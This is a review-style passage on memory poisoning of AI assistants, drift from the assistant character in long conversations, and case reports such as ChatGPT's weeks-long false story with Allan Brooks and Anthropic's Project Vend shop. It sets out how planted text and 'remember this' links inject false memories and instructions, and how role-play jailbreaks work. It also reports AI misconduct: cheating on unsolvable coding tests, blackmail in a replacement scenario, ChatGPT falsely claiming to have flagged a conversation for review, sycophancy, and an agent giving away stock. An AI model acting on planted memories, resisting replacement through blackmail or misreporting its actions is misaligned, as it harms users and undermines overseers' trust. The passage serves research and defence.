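In this invented example, a caterer's brochure contains a claim, in type too small for a person to notice, that the reader's company uses this caterer for all its events. An office manager asks an assistant to summarise the brochure, and the assistant saves the claim as a fact about the user. Six weeks later, the manager asks for help with a staff lunch. The memory system supplies the saved claim, and the assistant books the caterer without comparing prices.

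The chain can break at four points:

- **Reading.** The manager may never open the brochure, or the software that extracts its text may drop the hidden line.
- **Storage.** The assistant may ignore the claim or recognise it as manipulation.
- **Retrieval.** The memory system may not select the note when the manager asks about lunch.
- **Action.** The model may see the note and compare caterers anyway.

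Suppose the chances of getting past these points are 50%, 80%, 90% and 70%, each measured among the cases that got past the previous point. The whole chain then succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 25%. Quoting only the 70% figure would overstate the risk almost threefold. If the later request is to book a meeting room, the chances of retrieval and action might each fall to 10%, and the whole chain would succeed 0.4% of the time.

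Reading and storage have to succeed only once. In this example, 40% of managers have the false note stored, and each of their later lunch requests has a 63% chance of triggering a booking. If the requests are independent, three requests lead to at least one booking for 95% of those managers, or 38% of all managers. Further requests cannot raise the total above 40%, because the other 60% have no false note to retrieve.

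### Storage, retrieval and action in current models

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured the last three steps on six models. The study paired 700 realistic documents, such as news articles, legal filings and code, with false memories. In 500 pairs, the memory concerned conversation, for example a preferred brand, a political belief or an invented health condition. In the other 200, it concerned what the assistant should do as an agent, such as where to send files. One language model wrote the planted text and another criticised its failures until they produced a template that worked across many documents. The user always gave the document to the assistant, so the study did not test the reading step.

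When the models controlled their own memory, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the false conversational memories, Kimi K2.6 stored 95.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2%. For agent memories, the rates were 91.5%, 81.0% and 6.5%. The rates also depended on the attack template. With a simpler template, a fake user review added to the document, GPT-5.5 stored only 4.2% of the conversational memories, but Gemini 3.1 Pro stored 62.4%.

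The software around the model also affects storage. In some products, a second model decides what to remember. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a version in which this second model saw the user's question and the assistant's reply but not the document, so the false claim had to appear in the reply before it could be stored. GPT-5.5's rate for conversational memories fell to 75.0%. In a smaller comparison, changing only the second model raised the average storage rate from 24% to 64%.

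To test the later steps, Pulipaka and colleagues put false memories into the store themselves and began a new conversation without the document. Half of the new tasks related to the false memory. Once the memory had been retrieved, the models took the attacker's intended action in 60–89% of related agent tasks, depending on the model, and in 6–17% of unrelated ones.

The 60–89% range covers only cases in which the system stored and retrieved the memory. The paper's introduction mistakenly calls it a retrieval rate. The range cannot be multiplied by GPT-5.5's 99.8%, because that figure is for conversational memories, not agent memories. A separate analysis gives the proper calculation for five of the models, in a table covering 100 related agent tasks per model.

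| Model | Stored | Retrieved, if stored | Acted on, if retrieved | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 83% | 98% | 81% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79% | 99% | 83% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81% | 90% | 86% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 97% | 95% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% | 100% | 100% | 3% |

Claude's two 100% figures come from only three stored memories. In the larger test, it acted on 60% of the retrieved memories in related tasks, so its low total is almost entirely due to its refusal to store memories in the first place. That protection was much weaker for conversational memories. The whole chain succeeded in 52% of related conversations with Claude and in 41–74% across the five models. On unrelated tasks, the chain succeeded at most 5% of the time for either kind of memory.

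Some products skip the retrieval step and place every saved memory in the context. With that design, the success rate on unrelated agent tasks rose to as much as 11%.

Pulipaka and colleagues explain the effect of relevance by noting that a false memory works best when it resembles useful background. Assistants have a memory so that they can act on a user's preferences and constraints, and the model has no obvious way to tell an invented preference from a real one. This may also explain why memories designed to leak private data were among the hardest to plant, but once they were stored, all six models acted on them more often than on any other kind of agent memory. An instruction to send files to an outside address looks much less suspicious in a list of the user's own habits than in a stranger's document.

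In tests on live products, ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi did so in 22 of 25. These attacks had already worked in the laboratory, so the results show that they carry over to real products, but not how often a new attack would succeed.

Other studies report rates in a similar range. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) planted instructions through outside sources in two agents, OpenClaw and Claude Code. The average storage rates were 73.7% for OpenClaw and 66.9% for Claude Code, and the success rates in later sessions were 55.5% and 81.7%. Claude Code's success rate is higher than its storage rate, so the success rates probably count only cases where the instructions were stored. If so, the full attack succeeded roughly 41% of the time on OpenClaw and 55% on Claude Code. Digital Trends' *Hidden prompts can secretly rewrite an AI’s memory*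 describes an attack from New Mexico State University with a storage rate of about 98% and a later activation rate of about 60%.

An older attack called MINJA used only ordinary queries to the agent, with no planted document. Its reported success rates were more than 95% for storage in memory and 70% for the attack itself. According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, a later paper pointed out that those figures came from idealised conditions.

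### What happens over many sessions

Finding out whether a false memory fades or spreads takes more than one later conversation. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) ran agents through 155 sequences of 3 to 60 sessions. Each session was one ordinary office, travel, banking or messaging task, and its context began with only what the memory system retrieved. In one session, usually the first, something the agent read contained an added instruction meant to cause an action the user had not requested, such as a small payment to a stranger. The attacker did nothing after that.

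They repeated the sequences with five open-source memory systems. In the results below, the agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, every task in a sequence came from the same area of work, and another model had refined the planted text for each memory system.

| Memory system | What it keeps | Later tasks in which it retrieved the planted text | Later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted | Sequences with at least one such task |
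|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes on whole sessions | 93% | 44% | 71% |
| Memora | Short facts linked to the original sessions | 93% | 30% | 67% |
| Letta | Core notes supplied every time, plus a searchable history | 72% | 46% | 51% |
| Mem0 | Short extracted facts | 72% | 21% | 40% |
| Graphiti | A graph of people, things and their relations | 31% | 9% | 30% |

Differences in storage explain little of this spread, since four of the systems stored at least part of the planted text more than 95% of the time and Mem0 did so 77% of the time. Graphiti always stored it but usually returned only extracted relations, which could leave out the instruction. With Letta, the attack reached a later task in fewer sequences than with A-MEM or Memora, but in those sequences it affected most of the later tasks. Without the refinement, the attack reached at least one later task in 15–46% of sequences.

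Even after retrieval, the agent followed the refined instruction in only 29–64% of tasks, compared with 60–89% in *Hidden in Memory*. A likely reason is that Pulipaka and colleagues wrote their related tasks to match the false memory, while the *MemoryDojo* agent worked through whatever task came next in the sequence.

A test that stopped after the first session would have missed much of the effect. With A-MEM and the refined text, the agent obeyed the instruction in 19% of the sessions in which it first read it, but in 44% of later tasks. With the unrefined text, the immediate effect was larger. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, a researcher's account of 2,614 simulated attacks, also reports that some of the attacks looked normal at every step and had effects only in later interactions.

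Planted text also led to new memories that repeated it. After each session, the memory system received a record of what the agent had done, without the retrieved memories, to keep old notes from being stored again. But if the agent had obeyed a planted instruction, the record described it doing so, and that description became a new memory. With the refined text, 37–63% of the sessions that retrieved any planted content retrieved at least one of these new memories. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that several matching memories can make an instruction look like an established practice. This resembles the finding that models comply more readily after a history of apparent compliance, but *MemoryDojo* did not remove the copies to test whether they caused the later actions.

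In sequences that mixed different kinds of work, the share of affected tasks fell as more sessions passed in four of the systems. With Letta, it stayed at around 15% even after more than 30 sessions, probably because the planted text had reached the core notes that Letta supplies to every session.

The attack succeeded less often when the memory was already well filled. When Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues first loaded an average of 48 harmless conversations, the attack affected about 5% of later tasks with A-MEM and Memora, and none with Letta. The existing notes may have kept the planted text out of Letta's core memory. Experiments that start with an empty memory may therefore overstate the risk for long-time users. But even a 5% rate adds up over a long sequence of tasks, and with Memora the attack succeeded at least once in 45% of sequences.

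Storing many other memories also protects less when the request closely matches the false one. Pulipaka and colleagues hid false memories among 40 to 60 others, and a search by similarity of meaning still found at least 90% of the false ones when the request was related.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) argues that security conflicts with usefulness in agent memory, because saving and retrieving more information helps an agent with long tasks but also lets in more planted text. The *MemoryDojo* results partly support this. A-MEM and Memora were the best at answering questions about the harmless conversations and also the most vulnerable. But Graphiti completed more ordinary tasks than the others and was among the least vulnerable, so the conflict may depend on what the agent needs to remember.

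### Memory poisoning outside the laboratory

The best-documented real cases come from marketing. Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers found 50 distinct prompts in links to AI assistants in email traffic (Microsoft, 2026). The prompts came from 31 companies, in fields including finance, health and law, and tried to make an assistant remember a company favourably. Many were behind buttons that offered to summarise a page. Clicking the button opened the user's assistant with a pre-filled message that asked for the summary and also told the assistant to treat the company as a trusted source in future. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that their makers promote as a way to increase a website's visibility in AI answers.

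These links are harder to recognise than text planted in a document because the instruction arrives as the user's own message. Users often ask assistants to remember things, so an assistant that distrusts documents could still accept the request.

The 50 prompts show that companies are trying to poison assistants' memories, but not how often they succeed. Microsoft does not report how many users clicked, how many assistants saved the claim or whether any later recommendation changed. It says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours. Microsoft also sells security products, including the one its report suggests for finding such links.

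In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says that attackers do not yet use memory poisoning widely and that most examples come from researchers. This is compatible with Microsoft's report, in which every case involved a legitimate business rather than criminals. But the lack of known criminal cases is weak evidence that there are none, because, as Kasabji points out, such an attack may leave no malware or stolen password for security software to find.

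### Errors with no attacker

A false statement can also enter a model's memory or context by accident. *MemSecBench* (2026), a test of memory security, gives the example of an agent that handles new suppliers. The system omits the time limit when it saves a temporary instruction, and the agent later applies the instruction as a permanent rule.

Within a single conversation, the model can supply the false statement itself. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) split the instructions for six kinds of task, including programming and school mathematics, into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn and gave no false information. In more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models, performance was on average 39% lower than when the model received the full instructions at once. When the user sent all the pieces in one message,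 the models kept 95.1% of their full-instruction performance, so rewording the instructions explains little of the drop.

The models could often still do the tasks, but their results became much less consistent. Their scores in the best tenth of runs fell by only 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to answer before they had all the information, filled the gaps with guesses and then relied on those guesses.

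*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, includes a conversation about counting calories. In its first reply, Llama 3.1 8B described four pastries unrelated to the problem. It kept revising these details as the user supplied the real ones, and in the end gave the calories for one item instead of the total.

Laban and colleagues also added a last message that told the model its earlier answers were wrong and restated every requirement. Performance improved but stayed below the single-message level, even though the model had extra attempts. Since the last message contained everything the model needed, the earlier conversation must have lowered its performance. This was partly because models relied on their own wrong guesses, but they also gave too little weight to information from the middle of the conversation.

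The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the drop in accuracy shrank from 39% to 33% when the team tested later models, and to 10–20% for some models on Python programming. Laban suspects that real users, who sometimes change their minds, would cause larger losses than the simulated ones.

A model's own wrong guesses and an attacker's poisoned text both leave a false statement where the model will read it again, but they call for different defences. An attacker chooses the statement to serve a purpose, so the resulting errors all favour the same company or send data to the same address, and a filter on outside text may catch the statement. The model's own guesses lead to more varied errors and never pass through such a filter. Starting a new conversation, as Laban and colleagues recommend, removes the guesses unless the memory system has saved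 them, but a poisoned memory can carry over.

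## Measurements inside the model: drift away from the assistant character

Developers train a language model to play one character, a helpful assistant, nearly all the time, as Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* explains. Researchers with access to a model's internal numbers can measure how far it drifts from that character during a conversation. In three open models, talk about feelings or about the model's own nature caused drift without any attack, while coding and writing caused very little. The subject of a conversation seems to affect drift more than its length does.

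### Activations and directions

As a model reads, it turns each word into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises them in a series of stages called layers. Texts with similar meanings tend to produce similar activations, so researchers can look for a pattern that goes with a trait such as politeness.

In this invented example, each reply has only two activations. Polite replies average (4, 1) and rude ones average (1, 5). Subtracting the rude average from the polite one gives (3, −4), a direction that points from rudeness to politeness. Dividing by its length, 5, gives (0.6, −0.8). To place a new reply on this scale, researchers multiply each of its activations by the matching number and add the results. A reply at (3, 2) scores 1.8 − 1.6 = 0.2. The polite average scores 1.6 and the rude average −3.4, so the new reply is closer to the polite average.

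The score shows only a correlation. If the polite replies were also longer, the direction might track length rather than politeness. To test for a cause, researchers add the direction to the activations while the model writes, a method called steering, and check whether the replies become more polite. Steering shows that a direction can change behaviour, but other processes in the model may normally produce it.

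### Finding the Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the direction that separates the assistant from other characters. They used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and found the direction in five steps:

1. They listed 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, with five instructions for playing each one.
2. Each model answered 240 questions under each instruction, which gave 1,200 replies per role.
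3. A judge model sorted the replies by how fully they expressed the role, and the researchers dropped those that did not express it.
4. They averaged the activations over the remaining replies to get one average per role.
5. They did the same for 1,200 replies in the model's normal character, then subtracted the mean of the fully played roles.

Any two sets of replies differ somewhat on average, so the subtraction alone does not show that the direction is important within the model. Lu and colleagues therefore also calculated the main direction along which the roles differed from one another, without using the normal replies. In the middle layer of each model, that direction had a similarity of more than 0.71 to the Assistant Axis, where 1 would mean identical.

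Steering gave causal evidence that drift away from the assistant character changes how models behave. When instructed to act as a debugger, Qwen still gave its name as Qwen, but when also steered away from the assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Jailbreaks that tell the model to play a harmful character succeeded 65.3–88.5% of the time without steering, and less often when the researchers steered the models towards the assistant. The steered models usually still answered, but with harmless advice.

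The axis is probably not the only direction that would work. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar direction from assistant and role-play text but uses it only as a measuring scale, without claiming that it is the only direction for the assistant.

### Drift without an attacker

Lu and colleagues then tracked each model through 100 conversations in each of four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. Another model played the user for up to 15 turns per conversation. The tested model had no system prompt, and the simulated user did not try to jailbreak it.

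All three models drifted only slightly during coding and writing, staying within the assistant's usual range. They drifted much further in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. The pattern was the same with three different models playing the user. Requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations kept a model in the assistant character. Models drifted when the user disclosed emotional distress, asked for a particular literary voice or pressed them to reflect on their own workings.

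The content of the user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in the model's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on where the model was before. Their analysis does not fully establish this, because a message about grief or a software bug also reveals the subject of the whole conversation, and the subject alone could predict the position.

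One of their case studies does support the conclusion. After a jailbreak made Qwen play a broker of inside information, its first replies were far from the assistant end. Several ordinary requests for explanations brought its replies back into the normal range. Qwen then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the runs, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions. At least in this case, the effect of the jailbreak wore off as the conversation turned to practical matters.

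### Position on the axis and harmful replies

To test whether drift makes harmful replies more likely, Lu and colleagues prepared 2,750 opening turns in which a model played one of the 275 roles and answered a harmless question. They then followed each opening with each of 440 harmful questions. The further the first reply was from the assistant character, the more often the second was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. This distance therefore accounted for roughly 15–27% of the variation in harmful replies.

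Much of the rest depended on which character the model was playing. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies. Models near the assistant end rarely gave harmful replies. Leaving the assistant character seems to make such replies possible, but not likely.

This experiment shows a correlation, because the role instruction could have changed both the model's position on the axis and its willingness to help. Steering along the axis can affect harmful replies, but this was tested on role-play jailbreaks rather than long conversations. For longer conversations, the causal evidence is a few case studies in which Lu and colleagues replayed the user's messages while limiting how far the activations could move, and the replies became safer. Nobody has yet measured how much of the harm in a long hostile conversation comes from drift along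 this axis. The three models are also well behind current ones and were run without a reasoning mode.

### Drift after real coding sessions

In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) reached a different result for coding. They collected 57 long sessions from people who had agreed to share them, mostly programmers working with an AI agent. At chosen points they copied the session, asked an unrelated question in the copy and then discarded the copy, so the question could not affect the rest of the session.

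The main questions invited personal answers, such as a favourite programming language. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). The tested model also answered the same questions after meaningless filler text with the same length and structure as the real session. The drift gap is the score after filler minus the score after the real session.

Ding and colleagues tested 23 models from 10 organisations on one session of 1,242 turns. The gap was at least 0.30 points in 17 of the models. The table shows six of the 23.

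| Model | Score after filler | Score after coding session | Drift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.38 | 1.73 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 2.95 | 2.57 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

Llama and Claude Opus 4.1 both had gaps near zero, but for different reasons. Llama scored high in both conditions, so its character was stable. Claude Opus 4.1 scored low in both, meaning it gave personal answers even after filler, so it had little room to drift further. Ding and colleagues regard Claude's lack of drift as an important open question, but its low starting score may explain much of it.

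The size of the drift also depends on the judge. Across all 57 sessions, the average gap for Claude Sonnet 5 was 0.17 points with the main judge but 0.04 with five judges together, and the five disagreed on whether it was positive. The order of the models was more consistent. In tests added in September 2026 and scored by the main judge, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, while GPT-6 had almost none.

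These scores measure tone and stated preferences. The models still identified themselves as AI, and coding text had no effect on simple factual answers. A developer might not object to an assistant that names a favourite language. However, four Claude models did show some practical harm, breaking a simple formatting instruction 17.5 to 52.9 percentage points more often after the coding session than after filler. The benchmark did not include harmful requests, so it cannot show whether drift weakens refusals.

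### Session length or the measure?

The coding sessions in *ContextEcho* were far longer than 15 turns, but the results suggest that length does not explain why Ding and colleagues found drift where Lu and colleagues found little. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after one agent step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had almost none after five steps but also reached 0.68 by step 25. Across the 57 sessions, the gap shrank slightly between the early and late parts. The main tests gave the models a fixed-length excerpt, which could have hidden an effect of length, but the gap also stayed level in a repeat that used the full history.

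A better explanation is that the two teams measured different things. Lu and colleagues recorded activations while the model answered coding questions, whereas Ding and colleagues changed the subject and asked about the model itself. A model could stay close to the assistant character while fixing a bug and still give a more personal answer when asked what code it finds beautiful.

Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 32B appear in both studies. Llama was stable during coding by both measures. Qwen stayed near the assistant end in Lu and colleagues' coding conversations, but it had a positive drift gap in all 57 of its sessions in the other study, averaging 0.47.

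Ding and colleagues tested whether Qwen's lower position on the Assistant Axis caused its personal answers. They steered the model along the axis until its activations were back near their position in a fresh chat. If the lower position had been the cause, the judge's score should have recovered, but it fell by 0.24 points. The test is limited because they steered only one layer and did not check whether steering had damaged the quality of the replies.

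Imitation may also contribute to the drift. All 23 models read a transcript written by Claude and may have picked up its more personal style. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) found this kind of influence in 20-turn debates between models, though it measured the text of the replies, not activations. Claude Haiku's partners shifted towards its way of writing, and GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence. In *ContextEcho*, shuffled text and unrelated coding sessions caused about as much drift as the real history, so the kind of text mattered more than the events in it. Ding and colleagues have not tested whether all 23 models drift in sessions of their own.

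### Assigned roles that wear off

Drift can also make a model safer. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including a vampire and the computer HAL 9000, in dialogues of more than 100 turns. The researchers cut the dialogues off at ten points and asked the same safe and unsafe questions at each.

At the start, models playing a role answered more unsafe questions than the same models without one. As the dialogue went on, their refusal rate rose toward that of the models without a role. By the end, the number of word patterns that distinguished the characters' style from the ordinary assistant's had fallen by 41%.

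The roles faded faster when users asked for practical help, such as recipes or travel plans, than when they interviewed the character. Similarly, ordinary requests brought Qwen back from the role of an inside-information broker. In the interviews, the models also began to refuse safe questions more often, so some of the extra refusals were mistakes.

The role appeared only in the system prompt, so these results fit the account in which system prompt instructions lose influence over a long dialogue while trained refusals remain. The experiment shows that dialogue length changed behaviour, because the questions were the same at every point, but it did not measure activations and cannot confirm the mechanism. The earlier dialogue was also harmless, whereas a hostile user would try to keep the model in the role, as the interviewers did to some extent.

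### Signs that a model has changed its mind

A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.2 3B to recognise successful persuasion. The signs of success were clearest around the middle of conversations between people, but in the last one or two turns of model-written conversations. Llama only processed these transcripts and took no part in the conversations, so the probes detected when a participant was persuaded and could not show when Llama itself was.

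In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to tell factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. They included examples in which the user had asked for the opposite of the truth, to keep the probe from learning only which answer the model was about to give. They then measured how the probe scored both answers to each question at different points in a conversation.

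In a conversation about whether the model was conscious, the probe's scores for questions on that subject reversed within a few turns. The probe came to rate the claim that the model has conscious experiences as more factual than the denial. A conversation about the spiritual power of chakras had a similar effect. Scores for basic science questions hardly changed in either conversation.

The reversal may only reflect the role the model was continuing, rather than a change of mind. The scores reversed even though Gemma had not written the replies in these conversations. When Lampinen and colleagues used a script in which two models argued opposite sides, the scores swung back and forth between the two sides. A story clearly presented as science fiction had a much weaker effect. These results fit the idea that a model treats a conversation as evidence about who is speaking, but they do not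 show whether the model has adopted a belief or is continuing a character who holds it.

The finding also complicates measurements along a fixed direction. Lampinen and colleagues found that steering along the same direction could have very different effects at different points in a conversation. Lu and colleagues derived the Assistant Axis from answers to separate questions, so a given position on the axis could mean something different at turn 15 of a conversation, though nobody has shown that it does.

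### Emotion-like representations under pressure

A model has no body, but it learns from text that describes how tired and frightened people behave. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for traces of this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, averaged its activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. They then removed patterns that also appeared in neutral text, which left one direction in the model's activation space for each emotion.

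The directions responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user reported taking a painkiller, the "afraid" score rose as the stated dose became dangerous, even though only the number had changed.

Anthropic's research summary *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a test in which Claude was given programming tasks it could not complete honestly. The "desperate" score rose after each failure and was highest when the model considered cheating. To test whether the link was causal, the researchers steered the model. Steering it toward "desperate" made it cheat more often, and steering it toward "calm" made it cheat less often.

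In the other test, the model learned that its company was about to replace it and received compromising information about the executive responsible. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail 22% of the time, though the released version rarely does. Steering towards "desperate" raised the rate and steering towards "calm" lowered it. Reducing "nervous" also led to more blackmail, so removing every sign of anxiety would not necessarily make a model safer.

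*Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* shows why the causal test is needed. In a similar scenario, the open model Gemma 3 12B chose blackmail about two-thirds of the time. Its activations predicted which choice it would make. Steering along the predictive direction did not reliably change that choice, but steering along a direction from calm to desperate did.

The pressure in these tests came from failing code or the threat of replacement, not from a user who kept asking. The behavior closest to yielding is sycophancy, which Sofroniew and colleagues could also change by steering. According to *The geometry of yes*, the directions linked to sycophancy were positive, such as "loving", "happy" and "calm", and suppressing them made the model less sycophantic but harsher. Since the "calm" direction also reduced cheating and blackmail, an adjustment that protects against one failure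 could make another more likely.

Changes in the model's emotion-like activations may not be visible in its replies. When researchers increased the "desperate" activation, Claude sometimes cheated while its written reasoning stayed composed, so a monitor that checked only for emotional language would have missed this.

Sofroniew and colleagues found no sign of a lasting mood. The scores followed the emotion relevant to the current passage, and the "desperate" score fell again once the cheating solution had passed the tests. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues against comparing these patterns closely with human emotion, partly because they change the model's output without reorganising its attention, decision speed and motivation. A model may therefore have no equivalent of the fatigue that builds up in a person during a long argument. But earlier hostile messages can still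 affect its replies because they remain in its context.

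## Case reports and logs from systems in use

In everyday use, a chatbot has kept up a false story with a user for weeks, and customers have persuaded an agent running a shop to give away most of its stock. Records of such cases prove that a failure is possible and show the order of events, but not how common the failure is or whether the length of the conversation caused it.

In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot declared its love for a New York Times reporter during a two-hour conversation, and Microsoft soon limited the length of chats.

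### Three weeks with ChatGPT

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, talked with ChatGPT for about 300 hours over three weeks to a month, or 10 to 15 hours a day on average. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a mathematical formula with limitless potential and that the world's technological infrastructure was in imminent danger. Brooks was not trying to manipulate the model, and nothing suggests that anyone else was.

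*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses transcripts of Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT, which run to more than a million words. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, had Brooks's permission to analyse them. ChatGPT told Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands, encouraged him to build science-fiction devices such as a tractor beam, and urged him to warn government agencies about security flaws.

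Brooks stopped believing the story with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini. Gemini was a different model and had not written weeks of replies supporting the story, so it is unclear from this case which difference mattered. In Dutta and colleagues' experiments, a small model that had adopted a false claim usually answered correctly in a new conversation, so a new chat with ChatGPT might also have helped.

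ChatGPT kept making false statements after Brooks stopped believing the story. He told it that someone had to report the problem to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the conversation for internal review and had triggered both a manual and an automatic flag. When he asked for an update a few hours later, it said the conversation was awaiting human review as a serious incident. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot trigger a review and cannot see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation. Each of the model's two false stories matched what Brooks believed or wanted at the time. This fits the trained-agreement account better than the idea that the model had become committed to a particular belief.

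Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support team and described severe psychological harm. In its first personal reply, the team explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and the information it stored about him. The second reply was a general message about chatbots making things up. Brooks then sent files of problematic excerpts, but the team still did not address the details.

The transcripts may not match what the model had in its context when it replied to Brooks. Their million words amount to at least a million tokens, which is the most that even Anthropic's current models accept, so late in the episode the model almost certainly had only part of the history. Straight Arrow's *Why some chatbots keep talking when they’ve stopped making sense* reports a researcher's warning that when a system summarises the older parts of a conversation, odd behaviour can end up in the summary. Nobody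 outside OpenAI knows what ChatGPT had in its context for any particular reply, so outsiders cannot rerun the conversation with some messages removed to find out which ones mattered.

### What OpenAI's classifiers flagged

Earlier in 2025, OpenAI and MIT developed classifiers that detect when a chatbot validates a user too readily, and OpenAI made them public. Adler later applied some of them to the transcripts. According to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*, in one sample of 200 messages, the classifiers labeled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% as affirming his uniqueness.

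If the sample was random, chance could have moved these figures by only about five percentage points. The classifiers' accuracy is a bigger source of uncertainty. A classifier for agreement will also flag a model that keeps agreeing with a user who is right, so the figures would be more informative if compared with the rate in ordinary conversations. There is little doubt about the general pattern, though, because Adler could read the messages as well as count them.

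Accounts differ on what OpenAI knew at the time. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers able to detect the problem but had not connected their signal to the rest of its safety process. Futurism notes that OpenAI had not said whether it was using them, and that OpenAI had called the work with MIT a first step but had not committed to using the tools. The evidence shows that OpenAI could have detected the behaviour, but it does not show that OpenAI saw a warning and ignored it. In reply to Adler's findings, OpenAI said that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the model responds to people in distress.

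### OpenAI on long conversations

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to his death over months of conversations. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines* quotes the company's response that its safeguards work best in common, short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* quotes OpenAI's blog as saying that ChatGPT may correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but may eventually give an answer that violates its safeguards after many messages over a long period.

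This statement is worth taking seriously because OpenAI has access to far more conversations than any outside researcher, and the admission could hurt it in court. But OpenAI provided no data with it. The word "degrade" is also misleading, because a conversation does not change the trained weights and can only weaken their influence on the next reply. The example does not isolate the effect of conversation length, since a person's messages may change a great deal between a first mention of suicide and a conversation weeks later.

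OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports that an update improved safe responses in long test conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI gives no starting rates and does not say whether these are relative changes or percentage points. If the 50% is relative, the earlier rate was at most 67%, because the new rate cannot exceed 100%. If it means percentage points, the earlier rate was at most 50%. Either way, before the update ChatGPT failed to give the intended response in at least a third of the suicide and self-harm tests. OpenAI designed those tests to be difficult, so the failure rate in ordinary use was probably much lower.

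The update also complicates the idea that a long history weakens a model. It was meant to help ChatGPT use that history to recognise when earlier signs of distress reveal danger in a request that would look ordinary on its own.

### A shop under pressure from its customers

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. The first phase lasted a month, according to Al-Sibai, a writer for Futurism. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Its system prompt included an instruction to make a profit. The customers, who were Anthropic employees, immediately tried to make it misbehave.

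Anthropic reports that employees talked Claudius into issuing numerous discount codes and into lowering prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned the point of a staff discount in a shop where nearly every customer was staff, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

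Customers could get Claudius to lower its prices, but it refused the same customers' orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. This difference would be expected under the fading-instructions account, because the refusals came from training and the profit goal came only from the system prompt. Anthropic suggests a different explanation, that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests such as discounts. The shop's records are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

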